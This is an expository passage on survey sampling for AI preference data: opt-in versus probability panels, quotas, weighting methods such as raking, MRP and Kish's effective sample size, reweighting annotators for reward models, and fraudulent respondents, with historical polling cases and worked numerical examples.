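The most direct evidence on volunteers comes from asking them questions with known answers. In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center asked 29,937 US adults the same questions, and it reported the results in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023). The adults came from six samples of about 5,000 people each. Three samples came from panels that recruit by post from randomly selected addresses, and three came from opt-in suppliers, which used quotas for age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education. Pew weighted all six samples the same way and compared them with government figures on 28 topics, including voting, health, work and family life.

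| Average error, in percentage points | Probability panels | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, 28 topics | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Aged 18 to 29, 25 topics | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Hispanic adults, 25 topics | 3.6 | 10.8 |

Chance explains little of this. A simple random sample of 5,000 would be off by about half a point on average, even on an evenly split question. The three probability panels had average errors between 2.3 and 3.0 points, all smaller than the best opt-in sample's 5.0. Pew runs one of the probability panels and so has an interest in the result, but the benchmarks came from the government.

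Not all of the gap is due to who joins. Pew attributes much of the opt-in error to bogus respondents, who tend to answer yes to everything. This is a problem of false answers as well as selection, and the simple form of Meng's identity assumes true answers. All three probability panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, presumably because voters are more willing to join panels, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the right figure.

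Defenders of opt-in samples argue that probability panels are now self-selected too. Verasight, a company that sells survey samples, says that telephone surveys had a response rate of 36% in the 1990s, while today's most rigorous probability samples have a rate of about 1.6% to 3.4%. If only two or three of every 100 people invited take part, they seem unlikely to be just like the rest. Morris (2026) likewise says in *All polls are models now* that the idea that pollsters draw people at random has been out of date for decades.

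Meng's identity supports them on this point, since random invitations do not undo self-selection among the people who receive them. Suppose a company invites 150,000 adults at random and 3,000 of them (2%) reply. If people who like warmth are an eighth more likely to reply, the company will find 52.9% in favour of it, the same figure the developer got from volunteers.

Bradley and colleagues offer a partial answer. A given correlation causes more bias in a larger population. When Axios-Ipsos invited about 2,000 panel members and half replied, only those 2,000 could choose whether to take part at that stage. But this answer leaves out everyone who had earlier declined to join the panel. The correlation among the people invited can also be much larger. In the example with 150,000 invitations, it is about 0.008, some 40 times the correlation for the volunteers, and the bias is the same.

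We therefore can't infer the size of the bias from a low response rate or from the label "opt-in". The size depends on how differently people with different opinions behave at each step, which has to be measured. In Pew's results, the probability panels had low response rates, yet their average error was less than half that of the opt-in samples. These panels also have a practical advantage, because people can't sign themselves up, whether once or several times.

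Opt-in polls are sometimes more accurate than probability polls. Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, notes that they were in the 2020 presidential election. Sides also considers YouGov, which supplied the national samples for both Meta and Anthropic, better than most opt-in firms. Suppliers vary in quality, and Pew withheld the names of those it tested, so its averages may be unfair to the best of them. Verasight researchers Enns, Goranson and colleagues later put Pew's questions to their company's panel and reported that it outperformed all of Pew's opt-in samples. The result is encouraging, but a company's test of its own product on published questions is weaker evidence than an independent test.

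Jon Krosnick, a Stanford survey researcher, gave the most forceful reply of 2026 at AAPOR's annual conference in May. He argued that opt-in panels do not work, that weighting bad data makes the results worse, and that nonresponse does much less harm to probability samples than critics suppose. Novus' *Reflections from AAPOR 2026* (2026), by the chairman of a Swedish polling firm who shares Krosnick's view, summarises the talk but gives no figures. Pew's study supports the claim about nonresponse for most of its 28 topics, but the turnout error shows that nonresponse can still do serious harm when the topic is related to people's willingness to take part.

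In the abstract of another talk, posted on the events website Bay Area Science, Krosnick blames cheap, unscientific data for the wrong prediction that Hillary Clinton would win in 2016. Neither that election nor 2020, which points the other way, can settle the matter. Comparisons across many topics are better evidence, and David Dutwin of NORC presented a newer one at the same AAPOR conference. NORC's *81st Annual AAPOR Conference* (2026) describes it as showing persistent gaps in reliability and bias between the two kinds of sample, though it gives no numbers and NORC runs a probability panel. In slides for the conference, Langer (2026) lists seven studies from 2010 to 2023 that found opt-in samples worse at estimating population characteristics.

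Overall the evidence favours probability panels, but it comes mostly from questions about facts, such as whether people vote or have a job. There is no official figure for how many Americans prefer a warm chatbot, so nobody has measured the gap in accuracy for preferences about AI. That gap could be smaller than the one Pew found if taste in chatbots has little to do with joining panels, or larger, since familiarity with technology plausibly affects both.

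Whether an opt-in sample is good enough also depends on the claim. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who heads its work on methods, accepts that opt-in and probability-based polls may give similar results for a simple question about all adults, such as approval of the president, but warns against opt-in estimates for young adults and for rare behaviour. By that standard, an opt-in panel might support the claim that most adults prefer the warm response, if the majority is large. It would be poor evidence of what people under 30 prefer, or of how many people treat a chatbot as their closest friend.

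## What quotas repair and what they leave

Developers who hire from an opt-in panel often use quotas to make the sample look like the population. A quota is a target number of participants for a category, such as women aged 18 to 34. Recruitment for that category stops once the target is reached. Quotas can correct an imbalance in the traits they cover, but volunteers may differ from the population in other ways. For example, Pew's opt-in suppliers all used quotas, and their samples were still much less accurate than the probability panels.

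### How a quota sample is filled

Quota targets usually come from a census. The American Historical Association's *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946) gives the basic rule: if 53% of people are 40 or over, 53% of the interviews should be with people of that age. A sample of 1,000 would then have 530 places for people aged 40 or over and 470 for younger adults. Once the 470 places are filled, the recruiter accepts only older volunteers.

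According to Pew Research Center, most panel companies set quotas on some combination of age, gender and region, but the combination and the categories vary by company. Software may also send each panel member to whichever survey most needs someone like them. Who ends up in a sample then depends partly on which other surveys are running at the time.

Separate quotas on age and sex are weaker than quotas on their combinations. Suppose that younger women, older women, younger men and older men each make up a quarter of adults, with "younger" meaning under 45. A developer who wants 1,000 people could ask for 500 women and 500 men, and separately for 500 younger and 500 older people. A sample of 500 younger women and 500 older men would meet all these targets but contain no younger men or older women. To prevent this, the developer can set a quota of 250 for each combination, or cell. Survey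 researchers call these interlocking quotas.

The lopsided sample may still give the right answer, depending on how opinions vary. Here are two made-up patterns of preference for the warm response:

| | Age and sex have separate effects | The effect of age depends on sex |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 45 | 40% | 40% |
| Women under 45 | 60% | 60% |
| Men 45 and over | 60% | 60% |
| Women 45 and over | 80% | 40% |
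| **All adults** | **60%** | **50%** |
| **Sample of younger women and older men** | **60%** | **60%** |

Interlocking quotas would give the right figure in both columns if the participants in each cell were typical of the people it represents. But every added trait multiplies the number of cells to fill.

### The assumption within each cell

A quota controls how many people from a cell take part, but not which ones. The sample gives the right population figure if the people who take part in each cell would answer like the people in that cell who don't:

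P(answer | cell, takes part) = P(answer | cell)

Selecting people at random within each cell would make this true on average, if everyone selected took part. With volunteers, it is an assumption, and filling the quotas does not provide evidence for it.

To see how it can fail, suppose that 30% of adults use AI often, but 60% of a panel's members do, and that these percentages are the same in every cell. Of the frequent users, 70% prefer response A to response B. Of everyone else, 40% do. The share preferring A is then

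in the population: 0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 40% = 49%

in the sample: 0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 40% = 58%

A developer who fills every quota for age, sex and ethnicity will still report that a clear majority prefers A, when slightly more than half of adults prefer B. The 9-point error is the difference between the panel and the population in the share of frequent AI users (0.30), multiplied by the difference in preference for A between frequent users and everyone else (30 points). It would disappear if either difference were zero.

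Suppose the overrepresented group in the original example were people under 35, who make up 30% of adults but 60% of the panel, and 70% of them prefer A. An age quota would halve their share of the sample and bring the estimate down from 58% to the correct 49%. A quota on AI use would make the same correction in the original example, but the developer would need to know what share of adults use AI often. Frequent users on the panel would also need to have the same preferences as frequent users elsewhere.

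*Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports a 2024 survey of two groups of Americans about the morality and sentience of AI. One group came from Ipsos and other panel companies, which matched it to census figures on age, sex, region, race or ethnicity, education and income. The other came from Prolific. According to the abstract, the Prolific sample was close to the census on age and sex and roughly right on race and region, but its members were more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI than the other group. The researchers concluded that Prolific could not readily replace a national sample for this subject. Because the Ipsos group also came from panels, the study can't show how far either group was from the public.

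### Gallup's success and the failure of 1948

Quotas made the pollster George Gallup famous. In 1936, Gallup and two rivals, Elmo Roper and Archibald Crossley, correctly predicted Roosevelt's victory with a fraction of the *Literary Digest*'s respondents. Gallup's forecast was less accurate than its reputation suggests. It was about seven points off, according to Lusinchi's later article about the 1948 polls, but Roosevelt won by so much that Gallup still named the right winner.

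In *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy*, Igo (2006) describes how Gallup's interviewers filled their quotas. Gallup told them which types of people to interview, by income, gender and age, and left them to find individuals who fitted. By 1940 Gallup had about 1,100 interviewers and trained them by post. They often judged people's income by their house, clothes or refrigerator, and avoided asking their exact age. Most interviewers were middle class and reluctant to approach the poorest people, which helps explain why the polls leaned towards white-collar workers and Republicans.

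Some of the imbalance was deliberate, because Gallup wanted its samples to represent likely voters and so included fewer people from groups it expected not to vote. Women made up only 34% of the sample in 21 surveys from 1936 and 1937. African Americans made up 1.9%, although they were about 10% of the population. Filling the quotas perfectly would not have made these samples representative of adults, because the quotas were designed to match likely voters.

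In 1948, the Gallup, Crossley and Roper polls all used quotas, and all three wrongly had the Republican Thomas Dewey beating President Harry Truman. Time reported that Gallup had Dewey ahead by 49.5% to 44.5% on the day before the election. The table in Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* shows that Crossley also had Dewey ahead by five points, and Roper by 15. Truman won by about 50% to 45%.

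Eight days after the election, the Social Science Research Council appointed a committee to investigate. The statistician Frederick Mosteller, who later studied the word "representative" with William Kruskal, led the work on its report. As Igo recounts, the committee identified eight steps in making a forecast where errors could enter, and found no reason to think that errors as large as those of 1948 were unlikely to recur.

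Accounts differ on how firmly the inquiry rejected quotas. Frankovic, then director of surveys at CBS News, says in *It's All About The Sample* that it recommended abolishing them and using probability sampling at every stage. Lusinchi argues that the committee played down the dispute over quotas because social scientists were trying to win a place in the planned National Science Foundation, and it did not want to advertise their disagreements.

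The 1948 election was not a clean test of quotas because, as Frankovic points out, the pollsters had stopped interviewing two weeks before the vote. Gallup blamed undecided voters and people who had supported a third candidate, Henry Wallace, but went back to Truman. If many people did change their minds after the interviews ended, even a poll with a perfect sample would have missed the change.

Probability sampling was also hard work. When Roper tried it in New York in 1949, one interviewer, Elizabeth Wagner, reported locked front doors, doormen who threw her out, and selected residents who were never in, though their neighbours were. Wagner asked who could blame an interviewer for trying next door. Quotas allow this substitution, which makes them cheaper and quicker, but people who are easy to reach then replace those who are hard to reach.

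British pollsters went on using quotas and had similar failures. In 1992, when interviewers still chose whom to approach, the polls wrongly pointed to a Labour victory. By 2015 pollsters were working online and by telephone, so interviewers no longer picked people by sight. *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls* (Sturgis, Baker and colleagues, 2016) found that the polls had badly underestimated the Conservatives' lead, and concluded that unrepresentative samples were the main cause. Taking the choice away from interviewers had not been enough, and in an online panel volunteers make much of the choice themselves.

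### Prolific's "representative sample"

Prolific sells a "representative sample" for studies in the UK and the US. The standard version uses five age brackets, two sexes and five ethnic groups, which make 50 cells. Each cell gets one place, and Prolific divides the remaining places according to each cell's share of the population in the census. Members who fit an open cell then fill the places, largely first come, first served. The minimum sample is 300 people.

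Some of the cells are very broad. The oldest age bracket is 55 and over, so a study could meet its quotas without including anyone over 70. Others are very small. Prolific gives the example of a group that makes up 0.2% of the population, which works out to 0.6 of a person in a sample of 300. The group gets one place, so one person's answers are the study's only data on it.

Researchers can instead choose a version that replaces ethnicity with party affiliation or region. The party affiliation targets come from Statista for the US and YouGov for the UK, so any error in those figures carries over into the sample. In the US, Prolific also offers a version that covers both politics and ethnicity, but limits it to 1,200 people, compared with 4,500 for the standard version, probably because so many narrow cells are hard to fill.

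If places are still open after 48 hours, the researcher can offer them to people of any age. Prolific may also move some of them to another sex or ethnic group. The company says that most samples are at least 90% full by then and that the final "accuracy" is usually 95% or higher. It defines accuracy as the share of quota requirements that participants meet. In its own example, 900 of 1,000 participants match their cell on all three traits, 80 match on two and 20 on one:

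(900 × 3 + 80 × 2 + 20 × 1) / 3,000 = 96%

This sounds better than saying that one participant in ten is in the wrong cell. If every participant had the wrong age but the right sex and ethnicity, the score would still be 67%. The score also doesn't measure whether answers are close to the population's, so the sample that put support for response A at 58% instead of 49% would score 100%.

Prolific acknowledges that its samples don't fully represent people who stay off research platforms, because all participants are Prolific users. It says it plans to add education and socio-economic status to the traits it matches. Matching on education would help, since online workers tend to be highly educated, but it would not necessarily correct for how often they use AI.

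### How PRISM filled its quotas

Kirk and colleagues used an earlier version of this product for PRISM's UK and US samples. They opened 300 places in each country, which they describe as the minimum for "a statistical guarantee of representativeness". Prolific now describes the minimum only as the number it needs to fill its quotas reliably. No minimum size can guarantee representativeness when participants are volunteers.

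The UK sample was fairly close to the census, especially with the two oldest age groups combined. The US sample leaned towards white, middle-aged people and had too few people in a category that included Hispanic, Indigenous and Middle Eastern participants.

The paper gives several reasons for the skew. Cyberattacks interrupted some participants, who returned after other people had taken their places, so both samples grew beyond 300. Prolific also did not yet match combinations of traits, which it now does with 50 cells. When a place took too long to fill, as could happen with places for people over 65, Prolific gave it to someone from another group.

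To correct the skew, Kirk and colleagues worked out how many of 300 people should fall into each combination of age, gender and ethnicity, then tried to fill those places from the participants they had. They selected at random from combinations with too many people and took everyone from those with too few. This could shrink groups that were too large but couldn't add people to groups that were too small, so both subsets fell short of 300. Some targets were impossible to meet exactly because they were fractions, such as 0.83 of a person for Black women aged 18 to 24. Other combinations, such as Asian women aged 45 to 54, had no participants at all.

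For the rest of the world, the researchers set quotas to try to cover each region. Because Prolific's members there are concentrated in Europe and North America, they capped each country at 100 participants. They balanced the samples by gender where they could, but did not match them to a census. Participants had to speak fluent English and live in the country where they were born.

| Country | Eligible members | PRISM participants | Participants as a share of eligible members |
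|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 389 | 77 | 19.8% |
| South Africa | 6,584 | 88 | 1.3% |
| Portugal | 3,284 | 7 | 0.2% |

These quotas stopped a few countries with many Prolific members from dominating the data, but they could not make each regional sample representative of its region. For example, every eligible member in Africa lived in South Africa, so PRISM's African quota could not include anyone living in Nigeria.

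### When quotas are enough

Quotas work well when a developer mainly needs certain groups to be present. To find out whether some older people think a warm response is patronising, a developer needs a good number of older annotators, but that number doesn't have to match older people's exact share of the population. Meta describes its subset of annotators as "balanced", and the word suits this kind of sample.

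Quotas also make comparisons between groups more precise. A group that makes up 12% of adults would get 36 places in a proportional sample of 300. Even if both groups were random samples, the margin of error for the difference between those 36 people and the other 264 would be about 17 percentage points. Giving each group 150 places would reduce the margin to about 11 points.

Comparing groups still requires that volunteering distort their answers by about the same amount. Suppose adults fall into two equal age groups, and 45% of the younger group and 15% of the older group use AI often, which still averages 30%. If AI use affects taste as before, 53.5% of younger adults and 44.5% of older adults prefer response A, a gap of nine points. But older people who join online panels may be unusually keen on technology. If 60% of the earlier panel's members in both age groups use AI often, 58% of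 each group will choose A, and the developer will find no difference between young and old. To recover the gap, the developer would have to know what share of each age group uses AI often and weight participants to match.

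## What weighting can correct, and at what cost

After quotas have controlled who gets into a sample, weighting adjusts the results by counting some participants more than others so that the sample matches known population totals. A developer can weight on traits that the quotas left out, such as how often people use AI, if participants reported them. Weighting removes bias only if the chosen traits explain why volunteers answer differently from everyone else, and it usually makes estimates less precise.

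### Post-stratification

In post-stratification, a researcher divides the population into cells, averages the answers within each cell of the sample, and combines the averages according to how many people each cell contains in the population:

estimate = Σ Nⱼȳⱼ / Σ Nⱼ

Here Nⱼ is the number of people in cell j of the population, and ȳⱼ is the average answer of the participants in that cell. Weighting each participant by their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample gives the same result.

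Take the earlier panel whose older members are unusually keen on technology, so that 60% of both age groups use AI often. For a sample of 1,000, half of them younger, the weights are:

| Cell | Share of adults | Participants | Weight | Prefer response A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, use AI often | 22.5% | 300 | 0.75 | 70% |
| Younger, others | 27.5% | 200 | 1.375 | 40% |
| Older, use AI often | 7.5% | 300 | 0.25 | 70% |
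| Older, others | 42.5% | 200 | 2.125 | 40% |

The weights bring the overall figure down from 58% to the correct 49%, and the nine-point gap between younger and older adults reappears.

The developer needs to know the size of every cell and have enough participants in each for a stable average. As with quotas, participants must also answer as the nonparticipants in their cell would have.

### Raking

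Raking needs less information because it uses only the separate total for each trait. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) call it the most common way to weight public opinion surveys in their Pew Research Center study, *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* A researcher might want the weighted sample to be 48% male and 29% college graduates. A computer first adjusts the weights to get the right share of men, then adjusts them again for education. If the second adjustment changes the share of men, the computer corrects it, and repeats the process until both shares match their targets.

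In the example, the age totals are already correct, so raking only has to reduce the share of frequent AI users from 60% to 30%. It gives each of them a weight of 0.5 and everyone else a weight of 1.75. The overall estimate is again 49%, but each age group's estimate is also 49%, so the gap between younger and older adults is still missing. This is because raking preserves the way traits combine in the sample, where older people use AI as often as younger ones. Researchers can also include known population totals for combinations of traits, as Mercer and colleagues did for every pair of demographic traits.

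### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

When cells are defined by many traits, most contain few or no participants. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) addresses this by using a statistical model to estimate the average answer in each cell.

The researcher fits a multilevel regression that predicts a person's answer from traits such as age, sex and state. If only five people from a small state took part and all five chose A, a plain average would put support for A there at 100%. The multilevel model treats most of that result as chance and keeps the state's estimate close to those for other states. Estimates for states with many participants stay much closer to their plain averages. The researcher then uses the regression to predict the average answer in every cell, including empty ones, and weights each prediction by the cell's population, as in ordinary post-stratification.

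MRP still requires the size of every cell, and it also assumes that the regression is right. A simple version has a separate term for each trait, so it treats age as having the same effect on men as on women. If the effect of age depends on sex, the predictions will be inaccurate unless the researcher includes a term for the combination. MRP also needs a new model for each question, whereas raking produces one set of weights for a whole survey.

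### What has to be true

All three methods need weighting variables that account for the link between whether people take part and how they answer. Omitting a variable that strongly predicts the answer can change the results a great deal. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, a 2022 paper, re-examined election polling in Michigan and found the results quite sensitive to omitting party identification.

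The population totals must also be right. Governments publish good figures for age and education, but there is no census of AI use. If the developer believed that 40% of adults use AI often, when the true share is 30%, the weighted estimate would be

0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 40% = 52%

and the developer would report a majority for A that doesn't exist.

Weighting also requires every relevant group to be in the sample. An opt-in panel has no offline members, so weighting can't increase their influence. Merging an empty cell with its neighbour, or estimating it with MRP, relies on an assumption about the missing people.

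Finally, *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) explains that these adjustments assume the answers are accurate. A bogus respondent who claims to belong to an underrepresented group gets a large weight and distorts the results more than if the data were unweighted.

### The loss of precision

When a few people have large weights, the estimate depends heavily on what those few happen to answer. If all answers vary equally, with variance σ², a weighted average has a variance of σ² × Σw² / (Σw)². A simple random sample of n people has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives a formula named after the statistician Leslie Kish:

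effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose a developer has 1,000 annotators, but the older half of the population supplies only 200 of them. Each older annotator gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each younger one gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is

1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640

The margin of error grows from 3.1 percentage points to 3.9. If the older half had supplied only 50 annotators, the effective sample size would be 190.

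Weighting can be worth the loss of precision. Without weights, the older half counts for 20% of the result instead of 50%, so the bias is 0.3 times the difference in opinion between the halves. If they differ by 20 points, weighting removes a six-point bias and slightly widens the margin of error. If they differ by less than about four points, the unweighted figure has the smaller expected squared error. Researchers sometimes cap the largest weights, which leaves some bias but keeps the variance down.

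In the balanced US subset of Meta's Community Alignment dataset, 9.4% of annotators had no more than secondary schooling, compared with roughly 39% of American adults. Weighting on education alone to support a claim about American adults would cut the effective sample size to about 490 for every 1,000 annotators.

Kish's effective sample size is much larger than the one in Meng's work, which also counts bias. A Kish effective size of 640 means that the estimate varies about as much as one from 640 randomly chosen people, but it can still be biased.

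### Pew's test on opt-in samples

In June and July 2016, Pew bought more than 10,000 interviews from each of three opt-in suppliers and asked them all to use the same quotas. Mercer and colleagues then drew samples of 2,000 to 8,000 people from these interviews, weighted them in 14 ways, and compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality surveys, mostly federal ones. They repeated the exercise 1,000 times.

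The 14 ways paired each of seven methods with two sets of variables. The methods were raking, matching, propensity weighting and combinations of the three. Matching pairs each person in a model sample of the population with the most similar participant and discards the rest. Propensity weighting estimates how likely each kind of person is to be in the opt-in sample and gives more weight to the less likely kinds. The basic set of variables was age, sex, race and ethnicity, education, and region. The larger set added party, ideology, voter registration and whether someone was an evangelical Christian.

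| Adjustment | Average bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 |
| Raking on demographics and political variables | 6.3 |
| Best result from any method | 6.0 |

The best procedure removed only about 30% of the bias. Demographic weighting removed little of it, perhaps partly because the suppliers had already filled demographic quotas. Adding the political variables lowered the average bias by a further 1.4 points. The more elaborate methods never outperformed raking by more than 0.3 points. Raking left the same 6.3 points of bias in samples of 2,000 and 8,000.

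The political variables helped most on questions closely related to them. Before weighting, the samples overstated turnout in the 2014 midterm elections by 32 points. The most elaborate method, using both sets of variables, reduced the error to 17 points, probably because the weights corrected a 19-point overrepresentation of registered voters. Some of the remaining error may come from people who said they had voted when they had not.

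Weighting made the estimates worse on questions about money. Participants were poorer than the public but better educated, so giving less weight to highly educated people corrected the education figures but made the sample poorer still. An AI developer could run into the same problem if a panel's less educated members are unusually keen on technology, because giving them more weight could move an estimate further from the truth.

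Weighting also reduced precision. For samples of 2,000, the average margin of error rose from 1.3 percentage points without weights to 1.9 with the four most effective methods, about the same increase as halving the sample would cause.

Mercer and colleagues did not test MRP, and their benchmarks were mostly facts about people's lives rather than tastes. But their conclusion probably applies to preference data too, since no method can adjust for a difference that the weighting variables don't capture.

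### The Xbox polls

Weighting has succeeded even with a very unrepresentative sample. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) analysed daily polls on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the 345,858 participants but 47% of voters, and people under 30 made up 65% of participants but 19% of voters. Before weighting, the responses pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

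The researchers applied MRP with eight variables: sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. These produced 176,256 cells, with an average of about two participants each. The researchers took the cell sizes from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008, so in principle they could have made the same estimates during the campaign. On the day before the 2012 election, their estimate of support for Barack Obama was 0.6 points from the result. The median error across the states and Washington, DC, was 1.8 points. For women aged 65 and over, who are unlikely to use a gaming console, the estimate was within a point of the 2012 exit poll.

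The result shows that a badly skewed sample can give an accurate answer, but the conditions were unusually good. People's party and previous vote strongly predict how they will vote, and exit polls record both. The sample was also so large that it included about 24,000 women, even though they made up only 7% of participants. A pool of 3,000 annotators with the same imbalance would include 210. The study also covered only one election, which the researchers analysed after they knew who had won.

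When Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox data for party as well as demographics, they also found that much of the apparent movement in the polls reflected changes in whether Democrats or Republicans were responding. A chatbot study could have a similar problem after a scandal. If people who distrust AI became less willing to take part, weighting by age and sex would not reveal the change.

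A developer has no equivalent of past votes to weight by. The closest may be how often people use AI and how they feel about it, but the population figures for these would have to come from surveys and could go out of date quickly.

### Weighting annotators

A developer can build weights into a reward model by multiplying each comparison's influence on training by the annotator's weight. In the earlier example, weighting lowers the share preferring response A from 58% to 49%, which changes the score gap from 0.32 in A's favour to 0.04 in B's. Weighting requires information about the annotators that developers seldom release. According to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which uses PRISM to train models on demographically balanced feedback, few public preference datasets include demographic detail as fine as PRISM's.

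Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used a method much like MRP to rank chatbots. They work for Prolific, which supplied 23,404 participants in the UK and US. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at once and chose a winner. They estimated a score for each of 28 models, with adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics, and then averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

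Correcting a pool's age mix therefore seems worthwhile for ranking models. But the study doesn't adjust for gender, education or experience with AI. Petrova and colleagues criticise Arena for relying on self-selected users, though Prolific's members are also self-selected.

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), which copies labels from underrepresented groups. Suppose a population is half type A and half type B, but each tweet in a dataset has six labels from A annotators and three from B annotators. The usual weights are 0.5/0.67 = 0.75 for A and 0.5/0.33 = 1.5 for B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR keeps the A labels as they are and includes each B label twice, which gives every tweet six labels of each type.

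Copying three of the nine real labels once each adds no new information. By Kish's formula, the resulting 12 labels have an effective sample size of 12²/18 = 8, slightly less than the original nine.

To test the method, the researchers started with 3,000 tweets that real people had labelled for offensive language and hate speech. They simulated A annotators, who were less likely than average to see offence, and B annotators, who were more likely, with differences of 5 to 30 percentage points. They then trained a small language model, RoBERTa, separately on a balanced dataset, two with too few B labels, and one corrected with PAIR.

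For offensive language, PAIR brought the model's predicted probabilities about as close to the true share of annotators who saw offence as training on balanced data did. The models trained on unbalanced data did worse, and their errors grew as the difference between the two types of annotators increased. All the models classified tweets as offensive or inoffensive with similar accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. For hate speech, PAIR did not help across the full set of tweets, possibly because hate speech was rare, but it did help on tweets that divided annotators fairly evenly.

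In this simulation, the researchers knew each annotator's type, and annotators differed only by type. Real developers have to guess at both. Suppose half the population are A types, who see offence in a tweet 30% of the time, and half are B types, who see it 70% of the time. The correct figure is 50%, but a pool of annotators that is two-thirds A gives 43%. If the developer records only sex, and two-thirds of both the men and the women are type A, copying the women's labels until the dataset matches the census on sex leaves the figure at 43%.

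### How well demographics predict judgments

How much weighting on age, sex and ethnicity can help depends partly on how well these traits predict annotators' choices. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 Prolific members in the US and Germany to rate chatbot responses to gender-related prompts. Each person rated five responses on five qualities. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages probably describe odds, because they come from an ordinal regression. If so, where a woman had a 50% chance of giving at least a certain toxicity rating, a comparable man would have about a 45% chance.

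Seven of the 20 possible links between a quality and gender, age, politics or ethnicity were statistically significant. Helpfulness, which is perhaps closest to an overall preference, varied only with age. People in the same group also disagreed a lot. Agreement about toxicity within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

In the study, results from models trained on different groups' feedback differed by about three to five percentage points. For example, models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's. Technical choices could matter more, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority rating.

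Other research also finds that demographics explain little of the variation between individual judgments. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) reports that they explain less than 10% of it for many language tasks. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes an analysis of eight datasets that reached a similar conclusion, but the paper also cites studies that found systematic differences by age, gender, race and education. Researchers have disagreed even about the same data. One team found that demographics did not improve predictions of who would call a comment toxic, while *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that they did.

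Weighting on a trait can be worthwhile even when the trait explains little of the variation in people's answers. In the example where AI use produced a nine-point error, AI use explained less than 8% of that variation. A trait that poorly predicts any one person's choice can still bias an average badly if the pool has far too many people with that trait. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) gives a real example, in which people labelled tweets as sexist or not. Differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else, yet the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator.

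If demographic traits predict ratings only weakly, something else accounts for most of the disagreement, and volunteers may differ from the public in that respect too. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for it in four datasets of offensive or hateful language. In the two they analysed in full, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself, but combinations of traits did. In one dataset, older conservatives gave lower hatefulness ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Raking on age and ideology separately could fail to correct for this if the panel had too many older liberals and too few older conservatives.

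Their method discards small or uncertain effects, so it may have missed some real differences. But they also found that groups of annotators with similar demographics can still make different judgments. They randomly split the 4,309 annotators of a third dataset into two equal groups with a similar demographic make-up, who labelled the same material under the same instructions. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both groups.

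Attitudes were often more informative than demographics. In the third dataset, the only annotator trait that mattered by itself in both halves was how much importance people placed on protecting the vulnerable. In the fourth, it was whether they minded seeing the particular comment or wanted it removed. A developer could ask annotators about these attitudes but would struggle to weight on them. No census records how much people care about protecting the vulnerable. Whether someone wants a comment removed is so close to the judgment itself that finding the population figure would require the survey the developer was trying to avoid.

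## Careless and fraudulent respondents

Quotas and weights rely on participants telling the truth about themselves and about what they think. Some people in opt-in panels make no effort to answer truthfully and take part only to collect the reward. Survey researchers call them bogus respondents. Most pass the usual checks, and their answers tend to push results in particular directions instead of cancelling out.

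### Carelessness, false identities and fraud

An inattentive annotator has given their true identity but has stopped reading the responses. Someone on their fortieth comparison of the evening might click whichever response comes first. The developer learns nothing about that person's preferences from those clicks, but still has their correct age and sex.

Other participants lie about who they are, usually to qualify for a study. If a 50-year-old claims to be 22, their opinions count toward the figures for young adults, even if they read carefully. People abroad can also pose as Americans. In Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020), 5% of respondents from a crowdsourcing platform had internet addresses outside the United States, most often in the Seychelles or India.

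One person can also open several accounts. Suppose that 50 of a developer's 1,000 responses come from a single person who makes the same choice every time. That is like giving one participant a weight of 50 and the other 950 a weight of 1, so Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of

(950 + 50)² / (950 + 50²) = 290

even though 95% of the responses are genuine.

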